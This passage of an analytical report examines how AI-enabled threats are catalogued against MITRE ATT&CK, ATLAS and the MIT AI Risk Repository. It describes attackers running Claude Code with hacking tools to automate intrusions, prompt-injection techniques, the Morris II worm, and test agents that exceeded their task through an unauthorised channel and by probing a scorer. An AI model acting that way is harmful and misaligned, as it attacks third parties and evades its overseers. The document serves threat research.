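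The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because the agents did pursue a goal. A coder could call them the adversary, and the break-in would then fit existing techniques well. The record would still omit that the attackers were a developer's own systems during a test. This changes what the defence should be, because a developer has control over its agents' training and tools that nobody has over a criminal's.

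### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic summarized what each account did, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from each summary, and mapped them to version 18 of ATT&CK.

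This gave 13,873 observed actions, all of which had a place in ATT&CK. They covered all 14 tactics and 482 different entries, which Guru and colleagues call "techniques" in one place and "sub-techniques" in another. The number probably includes both, because 99 per cent of the observations came from the Enterprise part of version 18, which MITRE says had 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques.

Most of the 832 attackers used Claude to prepare. 574 used it to develop capabilities such as malicious software, and only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. But use during live break-ins was growing. Between the first and second halves of the year, observations of Account Discovery, in which an intruder looks for accounts to exploit, rose by 8.9 per cent, while observations of phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

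Guru and colleagues also gave each attacker an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. It combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. ARiES adds its components instead, so someone who used Claude to build working malware still gets a substantial score even if there is no known victim. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, a score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

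By this measure, the share of attackers at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the increase.

The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to their risk score. The correlation was 0.27, so differences in the number of techniques account for roughly 7 per cent (0.27 squared) of the variation in risk scores. The number was also a poor indicator of skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

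The main example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the attacker behind a state-sponsored espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. It compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum score of 100. Yet it used 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics, a profile much like those of dozens of medium-risk attackers. The median attacker used 16 techniques, and several low-risk ones used more than 30.

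Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to what GTG-1002 built around the model. The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a computer with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. It connected the agent to open-source hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving AI models access to other software. Claude could then run the tools itself, examine the results and decide what to do next, from reconnaissance to data theft. Guru and colleagues conclude that this is a kind of danger "that a technique-frequency table cannot capture", and Anthropic states that ATT&CK has no identifier for it.

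### How much the study proves

The complete match between the 13,873 actions and ATT&CK is weaker evidence of the catalogue's coverage than it appears. Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts, and selected these 832 because it had enough detail to map their activity. Accounts whose activity was hard to describe in ATT&CK's terms were probably less likely to be included. Behaviours within an account could also have been missed, because Guru and colleagues counted the techniques they extracted from each summary, and a behaviour that did not look like a technique may never have been recorded.

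The result therefore doesn't show that ATT&CK covers AI-enabled attacks, or how often a full match hides something important. To estimate how often that happens, someone would have to list the important features of each attack before looking at ATT&CK, then count how many had no entry.

The comparison with GTG-1002 also depends on a score that Anthropic devised. One component measures how much the model contributed, so an attacker who handed most of the work to Claude was likely to score highly. ATT&CK technique counts don't measure this, so it isn't surprising that the two disagree. Guru and colleagues checked whether their rating of technical skill was driving the results. When they removed it, the top six attackers stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). The ranking therefore doesn't depend on that one component, but the check doesn't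 show that the score matches an outside measure, such as how much damage the attackers did.

GTG-1002's profile was unusual in some ways. It included remote logins through SSH and archiving of collected data, and the study found that remote services and archiving were three to five times more common in the highest-risk group than among attackers overall. Attackers who used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all attackers. Part of that gap may exist because the scoring gives such activities a high weight. Still, an analyst who looked at which techniques GTG-1002 used, and not only how many, would have had some reason to worry.

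Guru and colleagues report no figure for coder agreement, so readers can't tell whether a second coder would have found the same techniques. This matters for the comparison of 30 techniques with a median of 16, because one coder might record a single act under two techniques where another would use one. Anthropic also investigated GTG-1002 closely enough to publish an account of the campaign, and a longer summary gives a coder more techniques to find. Anthropic has published an interactive version of the mapping, but repeating the coding would require the summaries behind it.

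The profiles are also limited to what each attacker did with AI. An experienced group that used Claude only to write malware, and did the rest without AI, would appear to have a narrow range. The correlation between breadth and risk is low in these profiles, but it might be different for whole attacks.

Most of these problems affect the statistics more than the basic claim. One attack whose steps all match catalogue entries, but whose distinctive feature has no entry, is enough to show that a catalogue can miss an important feature. GTG-1002 appears to be such a case. A sceptic can check by searching version 18 for an entry on AI orchestration, without relying on the risk score. One campaign can't show how common such cases are.

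A future category for "autonomous" attacks would have to state how much human involvement it allows. Guru and colleagues write of AI systems executing large parts of an attack "without human intervention", while Anthropic says the agent in this campaign needed human input at a few key moments. Without a stated limit, coders would disagree about the case that inspired the category.

### Attack Flow and the defenders' reply

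Defenders of ATT&CK reply that MITRE built it to record what attackers do, and that attackers who use AI mostly do the same things. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a security company's account of version 19, AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the actions involved. On this view, the lack of an entry for orchestration is not a fault in ATT&CK, because orchestration, like the attacker's nationality, is not an action.

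Analysts can record the order of attack steps outside the catalogue. In *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a guide for people studying for security exams, Rees warns that ATT&CK is not a strict timeline and calls it "a vocabulary, not a checklist". He suggests using it with the Kill Chain, an older model that sets out the stages of an attack in order.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a more detailed tool called Attack Flow. An analyst uses it to draw each of the attacker's actions as a box, link the boxes in order and add conditions that determine what happens next. For example, the attacker logs in if a stolen password works and tries something else if it doesn't. The project is in active development, and the Center's *2025 Impact Report* has a chapter on version 3.

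*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE's team mapped the OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS and also drew the flow of the attacks. Doing both let the team identify "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A plain list of techniques can't reveal a chokepoint because it doesn't show which steps lead to which.

MITRE was also thinking about sequences before Anthropic published its study. In October 2025 it announced a complete restructuring of the detection advice in ATT&CK, partly to help users connect the steps in a potential chain of attacker behaviour (Beard, 2025, *MITRE plans to restructure threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework update*).

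This reply deals well with the loss that comes from splitting an attack into steps, but less well with information the catalogue has no place for, such as whether a person or an AI chose each step. An analyst could draw GTG-1002's techniques in the right order, and the diagram would look the same if a person had chosen them all. The table compares what each kind of record would preserve.

| Information | List of ATT&CK techniques | Attack Flow diagram | Cross-cutting label for autonomy |
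|---|---|---|---|
| Methods the attacker used | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order of the steps | No | Yes | No |
| Whether a person or an AI agent chose the steps | No | Only if the analyst adds it | Yes |
| Standard category for comparing cases | Yes | For individual steps only | Yes |

Attack Flow is also a format, so it can't serve as a baseline by itself. To mark a sequence as covered, a team would need a collection of diagrams of known attacks and a rule for deciding when two sequences are the same. That rule would be hard to write because two attacks by the same group may differ in several steps. If the rule required an exact match, nearly every attack would count as new.

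The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new threat. A company that wants to stop intruders from moving between its machines can use the same controls against a person and an agent, so the defenders are right that little has changed there. But a defence may also depend on staff having a few days to notice an intruder, and an agent that finishes in an hour would defeat it using only familiar techniques. A team looking for new pathways has good reason to record that case, whatever codes the catalogue assigns to it.

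### What MITRE has changed

The study's baseline was already out of date when the study appeared on 3 June 2026, because MITRE had replaced version 18 on 28 April. The new version split Defense Evasion, the largest tactic in the study, which Guru and colleagues found in the activity of 84.4 per cent of attackers. It also restructured Impair Defenses, one of the most common techniques, which 54.9 per cent of the attackers had used. The security blog Hermes Codex reports that MITRE merged it into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools. Researchers would have to recode much of the study to compare it with newer cases.

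Version 19 also began to address AI, adding techniques and campaigns that, according to Hermes Codex, document attackers' use of AI in live operations. The techniques probably included Query Public AI Services and Generate Content, because Rees lists both without marking them as new in version 20. Judging by their names, both describe attackers using AI for one task within an attack, not an agent running the whole operation.

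Anthropic said in June that it was discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK might include the behaviours it had observed. The next release, version 19.2 in August, was minor. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) records patches to existing techniques.

Version 20, released in October, made larger changes. The Enterprise part now has five more techniques and four more sub-techniques than in version 19. Rees names three of the new techniques:

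- Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection, which MITRE places under the tactic Execution. Prompt injection means giving a language model instructions that make it act against its user's or developer's wishes. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in something the model will read, such as a web page.
- Anti-Automation Evasion, which MITRE places under Stealth and which has two sub-techniques.

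None of these three covers an agent that links the stages of an attack. The two kinds of prompt injection are attacks on AI systems, whereas GTG-1002 used an AI system to attack others. Anthropic checked only version 18 for an orchestration entry, so a coder should check the definitions of all the additions before repeating the claim that ATT&CK has none.

MITRE does not appear to have adopted the proposal for cross-cutting categories, since it counts the same kinds of Enterprise entry in version 20 as in version 19, from tactics and techniques to campaigns and mitigations. The new campaign entry on the breach in Mexico might still help a team with a similar pathway, because a campaign entry describes a particular operation and can include how the attackers used AI even when the technique codes don't.

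ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, so it is not a better place for orchestration. It could probably include the part of the GTG-1002 campaign in which the attacker manipulated Claude Code, but the break-ins that followed belong in ATT&CK because they targeted ordinary government and infrastructure networks.

The July release of ATLAS kept all 16 tactics, and MITRE had not revised any of their definitions since November 2025. On 31 July, however, MITRE revised many of the recommended defences. The entry on aligning generative models, which means training them to follow intended goals and values, covers agents whose actions should stay within their assigned task. That defence is relevant to the Hugging Face agents, which went outside their task. A coder can note it beside the unmatched actor in the Hugging Face record, but should not change the verdict, because a recommended defence is not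 a description of the threat.

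## The case for building new categories from what does not fit

A team can first code its pathways against a published list, then study the ones that do not fit and revise the list to include them. People who take this middle view agree with the critics that every catalogue has gaps, but they use the catalogue to find those gaps.

The method, best-fit framework synthesis, comes from health research. Slattery and colleagues credit it to two papers. In 2011, Carroll, Booth and Cooper illustrated it with a review of people's views on taking substances that may help to prevent cancer. In 2013, Carroll, Booth and two other researchers refined it.

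It combines two older ways of working. In framework synthesis, researchers code their material against an existing structure from the top down. In thematic synthesis, they work from the bottom up, reading the material repeatedly until they see patterns in it. Best-fit synthesis uses the first for most of the material and the second for the leftovers:

1. Search for published frameworks on the subject.
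2. Choose the one that best suits the purpose, even if it has gaps.
3. Code every item against it.
4. Collect the items that don't fit and look for themes among them.
5. Revise the framework by changing a category, adding one or altering the structure.
6. Code again, and repeat until the framework can hold all the relevant items.

Suppose the team with forty write-ups does this with ATT&CK. The Hugging Face attack leaves several things in the residual, including the agents' unauthorised message board and their wish to learn how a scorer worked. If two other write-ups describe agents that coordinate through an unapproved channel, the team has a theme and can write a category for it. If no other write-up mentions a scorer, the team has to decide whether one case deserves a category.

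Once the team adds a category, the pathway that prompted it counts as covered, so verdicts against the revised catalogue would not show that anything had been missing. The team should therefore report its verdicts against the original catalogue and keep the revised one for later work.

### How MIT built its seven domains

Slattery and colleagues started their Domain Taxonomy from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2022. It was among the most cited frameworks Slattery's team had found, and Weidinger's team had developed it over several publications. It covered six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Within these areas it listed 20 narrower risks, half labelled as observed and half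 as anticipated.

The MIT database then had 777 entries. One researcher coded 100 of them against Weidinger's categories and discussed the results with a colleague. The entries that most often did not fit were about the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, or about weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Entries about competition between developers and about failures of governance also did not fit.

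The researchers created a seventh domain for the misfits that concerned safety and technical failures. They put security weaknesses in the old area on information hazards and renamed it, and they added competition and governance as new subdomains in the socioeconomic area. Most of the misfits therefore needed a new domain or subdomain, but the old structure remained.

In the second round, the same researcher coded another 100 entries and rechecked the first 100. The team broadened several labels because Weidinger's framework was about language models and some of the documents covered other kinds of AI. The researcher then coded the remaining 577 entries and showed the result to all the co-authors, who suggested the final changes.

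| Stage | Domains | Subdomains | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger's framework, 2022 | 6 | 20 | Starting point |
| After the first 100 entries | 7 | 24 | Domain for AI capability and safety; subdomains for competition and governance |
| After the next 100 | 7 | 22 | Broader labels; some subdomains merged or removed |
| After the last 577 | 7 | 23 | Dangerous capabilities separated from AI pursuing its own goals |
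| In the March 2026 paper | 7 | 24 | Multi-agent risks added |

The researchers made the separation in the third round after reviewing a category that seemed to be working. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" had included both what AI systems do, such as acting against their developers' intentions, and what they are able to do, such as persuading people or developing weapons. Entries of both kinds already had a category, so the problem didn't show up in the residual. The six steps don't require reviewing categories that seem to be working.

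Revision can also remove detail. After the first round, lethal autonomous weapons had a subdomain within the new safety domain. The second round removed it, and the researchers don't explain why in their notes. The final taxonomy mentions these weapons under "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", in the domain for malicious actors and misuse. A weapon that malfunctions and fires on the wrong people doesn't fit well there if nobody meant to misuse it. A coder could choose "Lack of capability or robustness" instead, but that code wouldn't show that a weapon was involved.

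Weidinger and colleagues also had a separate category for illegitimate surveillance and censorship. MIT's researchers merged it with disinformation, so their taxonomy is coarser here than its source. A team with a pathway about surveillance might learn more by also checking the older list.

### Why MIT needed a second taxonomy

Some risks that did not fit required a change of structure. Slattery and colleagues found that some documents classify risks by how they come about, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others name particular problems, such as "Noisy Training Data". Many risks would belong in two places on a list that mixed the two. The researchers therefore built a separate Causal Taxonomy, starting from a 2016 framework by Yampolskiy.

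Yampolskiy sorted dangers by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or independently, meaning from the AI system itself). Three MIT researchers tried classifying risks with a version of this scheme and found "cause" too broad, because it seemed to include intent and timing. They replaced it with "actor", then with "entity" after an expert objected that a tool is not an actor.

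They also wanted to separate unclear cases from those with an unusual cause, because one document discussed aliens. But in the next round they simplified each question to three answers, and "Other" now covers both risks with some other cause and risks whose cause is ambiguous.

Entries coded "other" are therefore ones that do not fit the taxonomy's own options, and they are more common in some categories than in others. On the entity question, the coders chose "other" for half the entries under "Loss of human agency and autonomy" and 41 per cent of those under "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". Many people and systems probably contribute to harms like these over a long time, so asking whether a human or an AI system caused them may not work well. Someone revising the taxonomy could read those entries for themes, as the researchers did with the entries that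 did not fit Weidinger's list.

### When multi-agent risks became a category

The published revision notes stop at 23 subdomains, before "Multi-agent risks" was added, so its date has to be inferred from other records. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the database had 43 documents in August 2024 and gained 13 in December 2024, 9 in April 2025 and 9 in December 2025. MIT numbers the documents in the order they were added. The five with multi-agent entries are numbers 61, 62, 63, 72 and 73, so the first three were added in April 2025. The subdomain probably dates from then, although MIT could have created it later and then applied it to those documents.

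Number 63, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, is probably the main reason for it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *New Report*, the researchers identified three main kinds of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that make them more likely. MIT's description of the subdomain uses the same three failures and lists seven factors of its own, from information asymmetries to security vulnerabilities. MIT's researchers seem to have taken most of the category from one specialist report instead of assembling it from separate risks that didn't fit elsewhere.

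An example from that description shows why the older subdomains were a poor fit. Some driving models had learned American conventions for making way for emergency vehicles, and others had learned Indian ones. Together they blocked traffic in 77.5 per cent of scenarios, although all of them were trying to clear a path. The danger came from mixing the models, since each might have driven well among others trained in the same way. A coder using the older list would probably have chosen "Lack of capability or robustness", which does not describe that danger.

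MIT's rules exclude documents about a single category of risk. All the entries from Hammond's report went into this one subdomain, so the report might easily have been left out of the database. Such narrow documents may be the ones that would show where a new category is needed.

None of the first 60 documents has a multi-agent entry. Perhaps none of them discussed the subject, or perhaps some did, but coders put those risks in the nearest available subdomain and nobody moved them when the multi-agent subdomain was added. Anyone can check by searching the older entries for interacting AI systems. Until someone does, the finding that only 7 per cent of documents mention multi-agent risks could be too low.

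The MIT AI Risk Repository team planned to report new frameworks and changed definitions every quarter in 2025 (*Repository Updates*, 2024), but it released two versions that year. Other teams that find a gap may therefore wait many months for the official list to change, and should keep their own provisional category in the meantime.

### Coding privacy incidents

Lee and colleagues used a similar approach in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (2024), but with real incidents instead of other people's lists. They compared 321 documented AI privacy incidents with a taxonomy that legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006. Solove divided privacy problems into 16 types, including surveillance, exposure and the use of data for a purpose its owner did not agree to.

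Of the study's 12 types of AI privacy risk, 11 came from Solove's 2006 taxonomy. The researchers added the twelfth, physiognomy, for systems that claim to infer someone's character or other personal traits from their appearance. Solove had no category for this, probably because few organisations were trying to do it with software at the time.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether AI had created the risk in each incident, made it worse or left it much the same. For example, they placed deepfake pornography under Solove's existing category of exposure but recorded the risk as newly created by AI. With only the category, the incident would have looked like an old problem. MIT's researchers did not ask a similar question because they were organising published risks, not trying to find out which were new.

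The two studies also differ in what a new category shows. Physiognomy is based on reported events, while an MIT subdomain shows that researchers, sometimes only a few, have discussed a risk. "AI welfare and rights" is a subdomain even though just one of the 41 documents that could be coded in 2024 raised the subject. Neither study sets a minimum number of cases for a new category, which helps people looking for new threats because a threat that has just appeared may have been described only once.

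### Sorting with no categories at the start

Some researchers would put the list aside and sort the pathways by what they have in common. A team would read all forty write-ups, give each a few short labels in its own words, and group the labels into themes. With no ready-made categories, the team wouldn't have to put a pathway in one that didn't suit it. The team might notice, for example, that nine pathways a catalogue would list separately under fraud, data theft and sabotage all depend on a person approving something without reading it.

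Slattery and colleagues started from an existing framework partly because this produces a coherent result faster than analysing every risk from scratch. That saves a lot of time with hundreds of entries from dozens of documents, but it may save only a few days with forty write-ups.

A more serious drawback is that themes drawn from the write-ups show how the pathways relate to one another but don't answer the team's original question of whether anyone has recorded them before. The team would still have to compare its themes with a published catalogue. Two teams sorting the same write-ups could also produce different themes, with no shared definition to resolve the difference.

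People who study AI threats have usually read the main catalogues, so when they sort threats into new categories they may recreate familiar headings without meaning to. Each entry in MIT's database was already a category, a type of risk that someone else had defined, so a bottom-up analysis of the database would still have reflected those earlier decisions.

Best-fit synthesis uses open sorting only for the cases that do not fit existing categories, where it takes the least effort. This works well if the unusual cases end up in that group, but coders decide what goes into it.

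### Forced fits and the single-category rule

When a coder puts a new threat in the nearest old category, researchers won't see it when they look for new themes among the items that didn't fit. Repeating the coding and the search for themes doesn't help unless someone also rereads the items already coded. If every coder forced the threat into that category, the framework would appear complete and the researchers would have no reason to revise it.

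MIT's researchers reread the first 100 entries in the second round as a check, and the co-authors separated dangerous capabilities from misaligned goals during their review. But one person did most of the coding behind the original taxonomy, and outsiders have not tested whether they would code the entries the same way.

MIT's coding rules made it more likely that risks would be forced into categories that didn't fully fit them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap and that many risks belong to several, yet coders had to put each risk in the "single most relevant category". For example, AI-generated disinformation is both misinformation and malicious use, but the coder could record only one of these.

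The Causal Taxonomy instead puts a risk that could arise both before and after deployment under "other", which at least shows readers that it didn't fit a single answer. The Domain Taxonomy has no "other" option, so a risk that fits two subdomains equally badly looks the same in the record as one that fits a single subdomain perfectly.

The combination may be the important part for someone looking for new threats. The hypothetical invoice fraud from earlier combined a planted instruction with a clerk who had stopped checking the assistant's work. Under MIT's rule, the coder would have to pick either "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" or "Overreliance and unsafe use". Either choice is defensible, but neither shows that the fraud depends on both the planted instruction and the clerk's failure to check.

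MIT's rule of one code per entry suits its main purpose, because the domain percentages are easy to add up and a risk that touches five subjects isn't counted five times. A team checking for novelty has less need of those percentages, so it can allow several codes for each pathway and record which parts each code covers.

The team can also send some of its matches to the second step. If it uses relation codes, every "narrower" match comes with a sentence about what the pathway adds to the catalogue entry. The team can add those sentences to the residual, even when the pathway counts as covered, and search them for themes with everything else. Asking whether AI changed the risk, as Lee and colleagues do, would serve a similar purpose.

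For a large database, rereading a random sample is more practical. MIT's coders placed 1,506 entries in the Domain Taxonomy. If a reviewer read 150 of them and found no forced fits, the reviewer could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of the coded entries, or about 30, were forced. This assumes that the reviewer can recognise a forced fit, which is easier for someone who didn't do the original coding.

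### The entries MIT left uncoded

The other 219 of the 1,725 entries (13 per cent) have no domain. The researchers gave two reasons for leaving entries out, and neither was that the taxonomy lacked a suitable category, so the absence of a domain doesn't show that an entry is a new threat.

The 2024 version of the paper gives separate numbers for the Causal Taxonomy. Of the 777 entries in the database at the time, 65 did not contain enough information to code and 43 did not meet the definition of a risk. The definition covers any possible unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI, so an entry would have to describe no occurrence at all to fail it, as the name of an ethical principle might. Some entries plausibly were like this, because many of the documents were about "AI ethics" or "social impacts" and only three of the first 43 documents explicitly defined risk.

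Losing most of these entries probably does little harm. The coding notes use "AI becomes dangerous" as an example of a risk with no clear cause or intention, and a coder would struggle to choose a domain for it too. But people often describe a new danger vaguely at first because they don't yet have words for it, so a coder who sets aside a vague entry might be discarding an early description of something important. The coder might also find an entry vague because none of the available categories helps make sense of it.

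The database is public, so someone could settle this by rereading the 219 uncoded entries and sorting them into those that are too vague, those that are not risks and those that fit no subdomain. That would be much less work than rereading the 1,506 coded entries. A team doing its own coding can avoid the uncertainty by recording why it leaves each entry uncoded.

The lack of acknowledged misfits is also weaker evidence for the taxonomy than it seems, because the researchers revised it until it could hold every relevant risk in the original database. Later entries are a better test. The list of subdomains grew by one as the database more than doubled in size, gaining 948 entries.

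That could mean that the 2024 taxonomy was already nearly complete, or that its categories are broad enough to absorb almost anything and coders preferred using an existing subdomain to creating a new one. Multi-agent risks give some support to the second explanation, since they became a category only when a whole report on the subject appeared. Checking a sample of the later entries for forced fits would help show which explanation is right.

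### The starting framework as a lens

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the framework they began with acts as a "lens" that affects how coders understand each risk, and that the result may not match how the original authors thought about their subject. To limit this, the coders worked from the exact wording in each document and tried not to guess what its authors meant. That probably prevented some misreadings, but it could not change which categories the coders had to choose from.

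Six of the seven domains in the finished taxonomy come from Weidinger's six areas. The seventh, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", covers a subject that Weidinger's framework left out. It has 26 per cent of the entries, more than any other domain, and 78 per cent of the documents mention it. This is the best evidence that the second step works, since a team that treated Weidinger's list as fixed would have had no proper place for about a quarter of the material.

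The seventh domain is also the least unified. It covers AI systems that pursue their own goals, systems that fail, systems that nobody can interpret, groups of systems that interact badly, and the welfare of AI systems. The researchers justified including welfare by arguing that "safety" could mean protecting AI systems from humans as well as humans from AI systems. Researchers who had started from an AI safety framework might have split this material into several domains and combined discrimination and toxic content into one.

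A team can find out how much its choice of starting framework matters by coding the same sample against two frameworks. MIT's first round used only 100 entries, so this need not take long. A pathway that fits only one framework shows a gap in the other, while one that fits neither is a better candidate for a new category, and the team should examine it first.

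## How the choice of baseline list changes the result

Coding the same pathways against two different lists can give very different numbers of uncovered pathways. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that failed or caused harm, into nine broad domains of threat. Every incident fitted a domain, so none was uncovered. But 36 incidents, or 27 per cent, went under "Unreliable Outputs", the domain for AI systems that give false or illogical answers without anyone manipulating them. ATLAS contains only what attackers do, so coding the same incidents against it would probably leave at least 27 per cent uncovered.

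An uncovered share is easy to quote without its baseline. Here, "a quarter of AI incidents are missing from the catalogue" would mostly reflect MITRE's decision to list attacks, but readers could take it as a finding about the incidents.

### How far the share can move

Data from the MIT review can help estimate how much the choice of list matters. The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues collected touched on an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. Suppose that a team's forty pathways are spread evenly across the 24 subdomains, and that a framework contains every pathway in the subdomains it touches on. The table shows how many pathways would then look uncovered.

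| Baseline | Subdomains touched | Uncovered share | Uncovered pathways, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest framework | 1 | 96% | 38 |
| Average framework | 8 | 67% | 27 |
| Broadest framework | 20 | 17% | 7 |
| All the frameworks together | 24 | 0% | 0 |

MIT's researchers fitted the 24 subdomains to these documents, so every subdomain is bound to appear in at least one of them. The zero in the last row therefore doesn't mean that the documents contain every possible threat.

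Real pathways won't fall evenly across the subdomains. A team searching for new threats will probably have more pathways on neglected subjects, such as multi-agent risks, than an even spread would produce. If so, more than two thirds of its pathways would seem to be missing from a typical framework.

The estimate also overstates the frameworks' coverage. A framework that mentions fraud in a single sentence counts as covering the fraud subdomain, though it may contain nothing like a fraud that depends on an AI assistant's memory. A stricter matching rule would show noticeably worse coverage in every row except perhaps the first.

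A list's scope, evidence requirements, level of detail and version explain most of these differences. Any of them can leave a pathway uncovered for reasons unrelated to whether the threat is new.

### Scope

A list's scope is the range of subjects its publisher chose to include. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications of AI risk, so they excluded documents about a single sector, location, category of risk or AI tool. This would rule out a paper solely about types of unfair decision-making or one solely about the image generator DALL-E. They also excluded non-English documents because they lacked the resources to find and translate them.

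A pathway can be missing from all 1,725 entries in the repository and still be familiar to specialists. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and an AI system trained on images from the old one begins to miss tumours. Radiologists may have discussed this for years in papers that the review's rules exclude. Slattery and colleagues suggest that people working on a narrow subject, such as medical diagnostics, use a taxonomy made for that subject.

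Of the 74 documents that qualified, 27 don't define the kind of AI they mean, 13 are about large language models and 10 are about generative AI. Several other terms, including "embodied AI", which covers robots, account for only nine documents between them. A pathway in which a warehouse robot injures someone therefore has fewer detailed entries to match than one in which a chatbot gives bad advice.

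To test whether a pathway is within a list's scope, the team can ask whether the publisher would add it given excellent evidence. MITRE would not add the hospital's scanner problem to ATLAS because it involved no attack. The team should record such a pathway as out of scope and check it against a different list, since counting it as uncovered would inflate the number of apparent discoveries.

### Evidence rule

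A list can omit a pathway within its scope because nobody has the kind of evidence its publisher requires. MITRE requires observed attacks for ATT&CK but also accepts realistic demonstrations for ATLAS. MIT's researchers required only that a qualifying document name the risk.

Morris II is a worm that researchers built to show that malicious instructions could spread from one AI email assistant to another. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists it among 26 case studies taken from ATLAS. The laboratory demonstration was enough to qualify the worm for ATLAS but would not qualify it for ATT&CK. If a team had described the same worm before anyone built it, it would have failed both of MITRE's rules, even though the idea was sound.

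The MIT repository is much more open to forecasts. Its description of the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons mentions AI as an automatic "fail-safe" in a country's nuclear arsenal. No such disaster has happened, and MIT's rules didn't require one for a risk to be included.

This is a serious problem for people who look for new ways AI could cause harm, because most of what they write describes events that have not happened. For that reason alone, ATT&CK will not cover a large share of their pathways. The team could have predicted this before coding the pathways, so the verdicts add little information.

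When a pathway does match, a strict rule makes the match more informative. A match in ATT&CK shows that somebody has used the method, whereas the MIT repository may list a method only because somebody worried about it. Cunningham and Dotter say that ATLAS has a filter separating emerging techniques from mature ones, so a team can try both kinds of rule there.

### Grain

Coarse categories produce fewer uncovered pathways than fine ones. MIT's subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", contains all of these:

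- a person who can't program uses a chatbot to write malicious software;
- a government uses an AI system to design a nerve agent;
- an army deploys a drone that chooses its own targets;
- terrorists use an AI system to find the most vulnerable parts of a power grid.

The four pathways have different actors, methods and victims. Security software might stop the first and controls on chemical suppliers might hinder the second, but neither would affect the drone. Coding them against the subdomains gives all four the same verdict and code. A fifth pathway with a new kind of weapon would get that code too.

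Huwyler's nine domains are coarser still. Of the 133 incidents, 81 went under "Misuse", which includes deepfakes, disinformation, attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training, and staff using AI tools without permission. Huwyler presents the fact that every incident fitted a domain as validation of the taxonomy. This shows that the domains are broad enough for recent incidents, but not that they distinguish between kinds of threat. A count of how many incidents fitted one of the taxonomy's 53 sub-threats would have been more informative, but the published results give totals only for domains.

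A team can compare its pathways with the MIT repository's 24 subdomains for a coarse check, or with its 1,725 entries for a fine one. For forty pathways, the coarse check takes 960 comparisons and the fine check takes 69,000. A faster way to do the fine check is to find each pathway's subdomain and then read only the entries in it. The coded entries average about 63 per subdomain, so reading them takes roughly 2,500 comparisons.

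Searching by subdomain can miss a match because each entry has only one subdomain. For example, an entry about AI-written malware could be under "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" or under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". The team should therefore also search neighbouring subdomains and read the 219 entries without a domain, which a subdomain search would miss.

Some entries are as broad as a subdomain, so the team should also report how closely its pathways match. For instance, all forty pathways might fit a subdomain, while twenty-two are special cases of an entry and only six are identical to an entry.

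### Version

A verdict on whether a threat is new also needs a date, because publishers keep adding to their lists. ATLAS had 52 techniques when Foundjem and colleagues copied it for their study, so at least 49 of the 101 techniques in the May 2026 version were added later.

Much of this growth concerned AI agents, so pathways about agents were more likely to change from uncovered to covered during that time than pathways about, say, facial recognition. Some additions probably described attacks that researchers had already published, so an earlier "uncovered" verdict on one of those attacks would have been wrong as a claim of novelty even when the team made it.

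MITRE releases a new version of ATLAS every month, so about six will come out during a six-month project. The team can record the version and date with each verdict, for example "uncovered in ATLAS 2026.05, checked on 3 June 2026". Before publishing, it should compare its uncovered and partly covered pathways with whatever MITRE has added since. Covered pathways need rechecking only if MITRE has removed or redefined the entries they matched.

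The MIT repository changes more slowly. Its researchers review suggested documents twice a year. They accepted 22 of the 44 documents suggested between May 2024 and March 2025 but only 9 of the next 78, either because they became stricter or because the suggestions were less suitable. They have promised to say on the website if they stop updating the repository. If that happens, more pathways would look new every year when checked against it, because people would keep describing threats after the last update.

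### The claim that ATLAS lacks known threats

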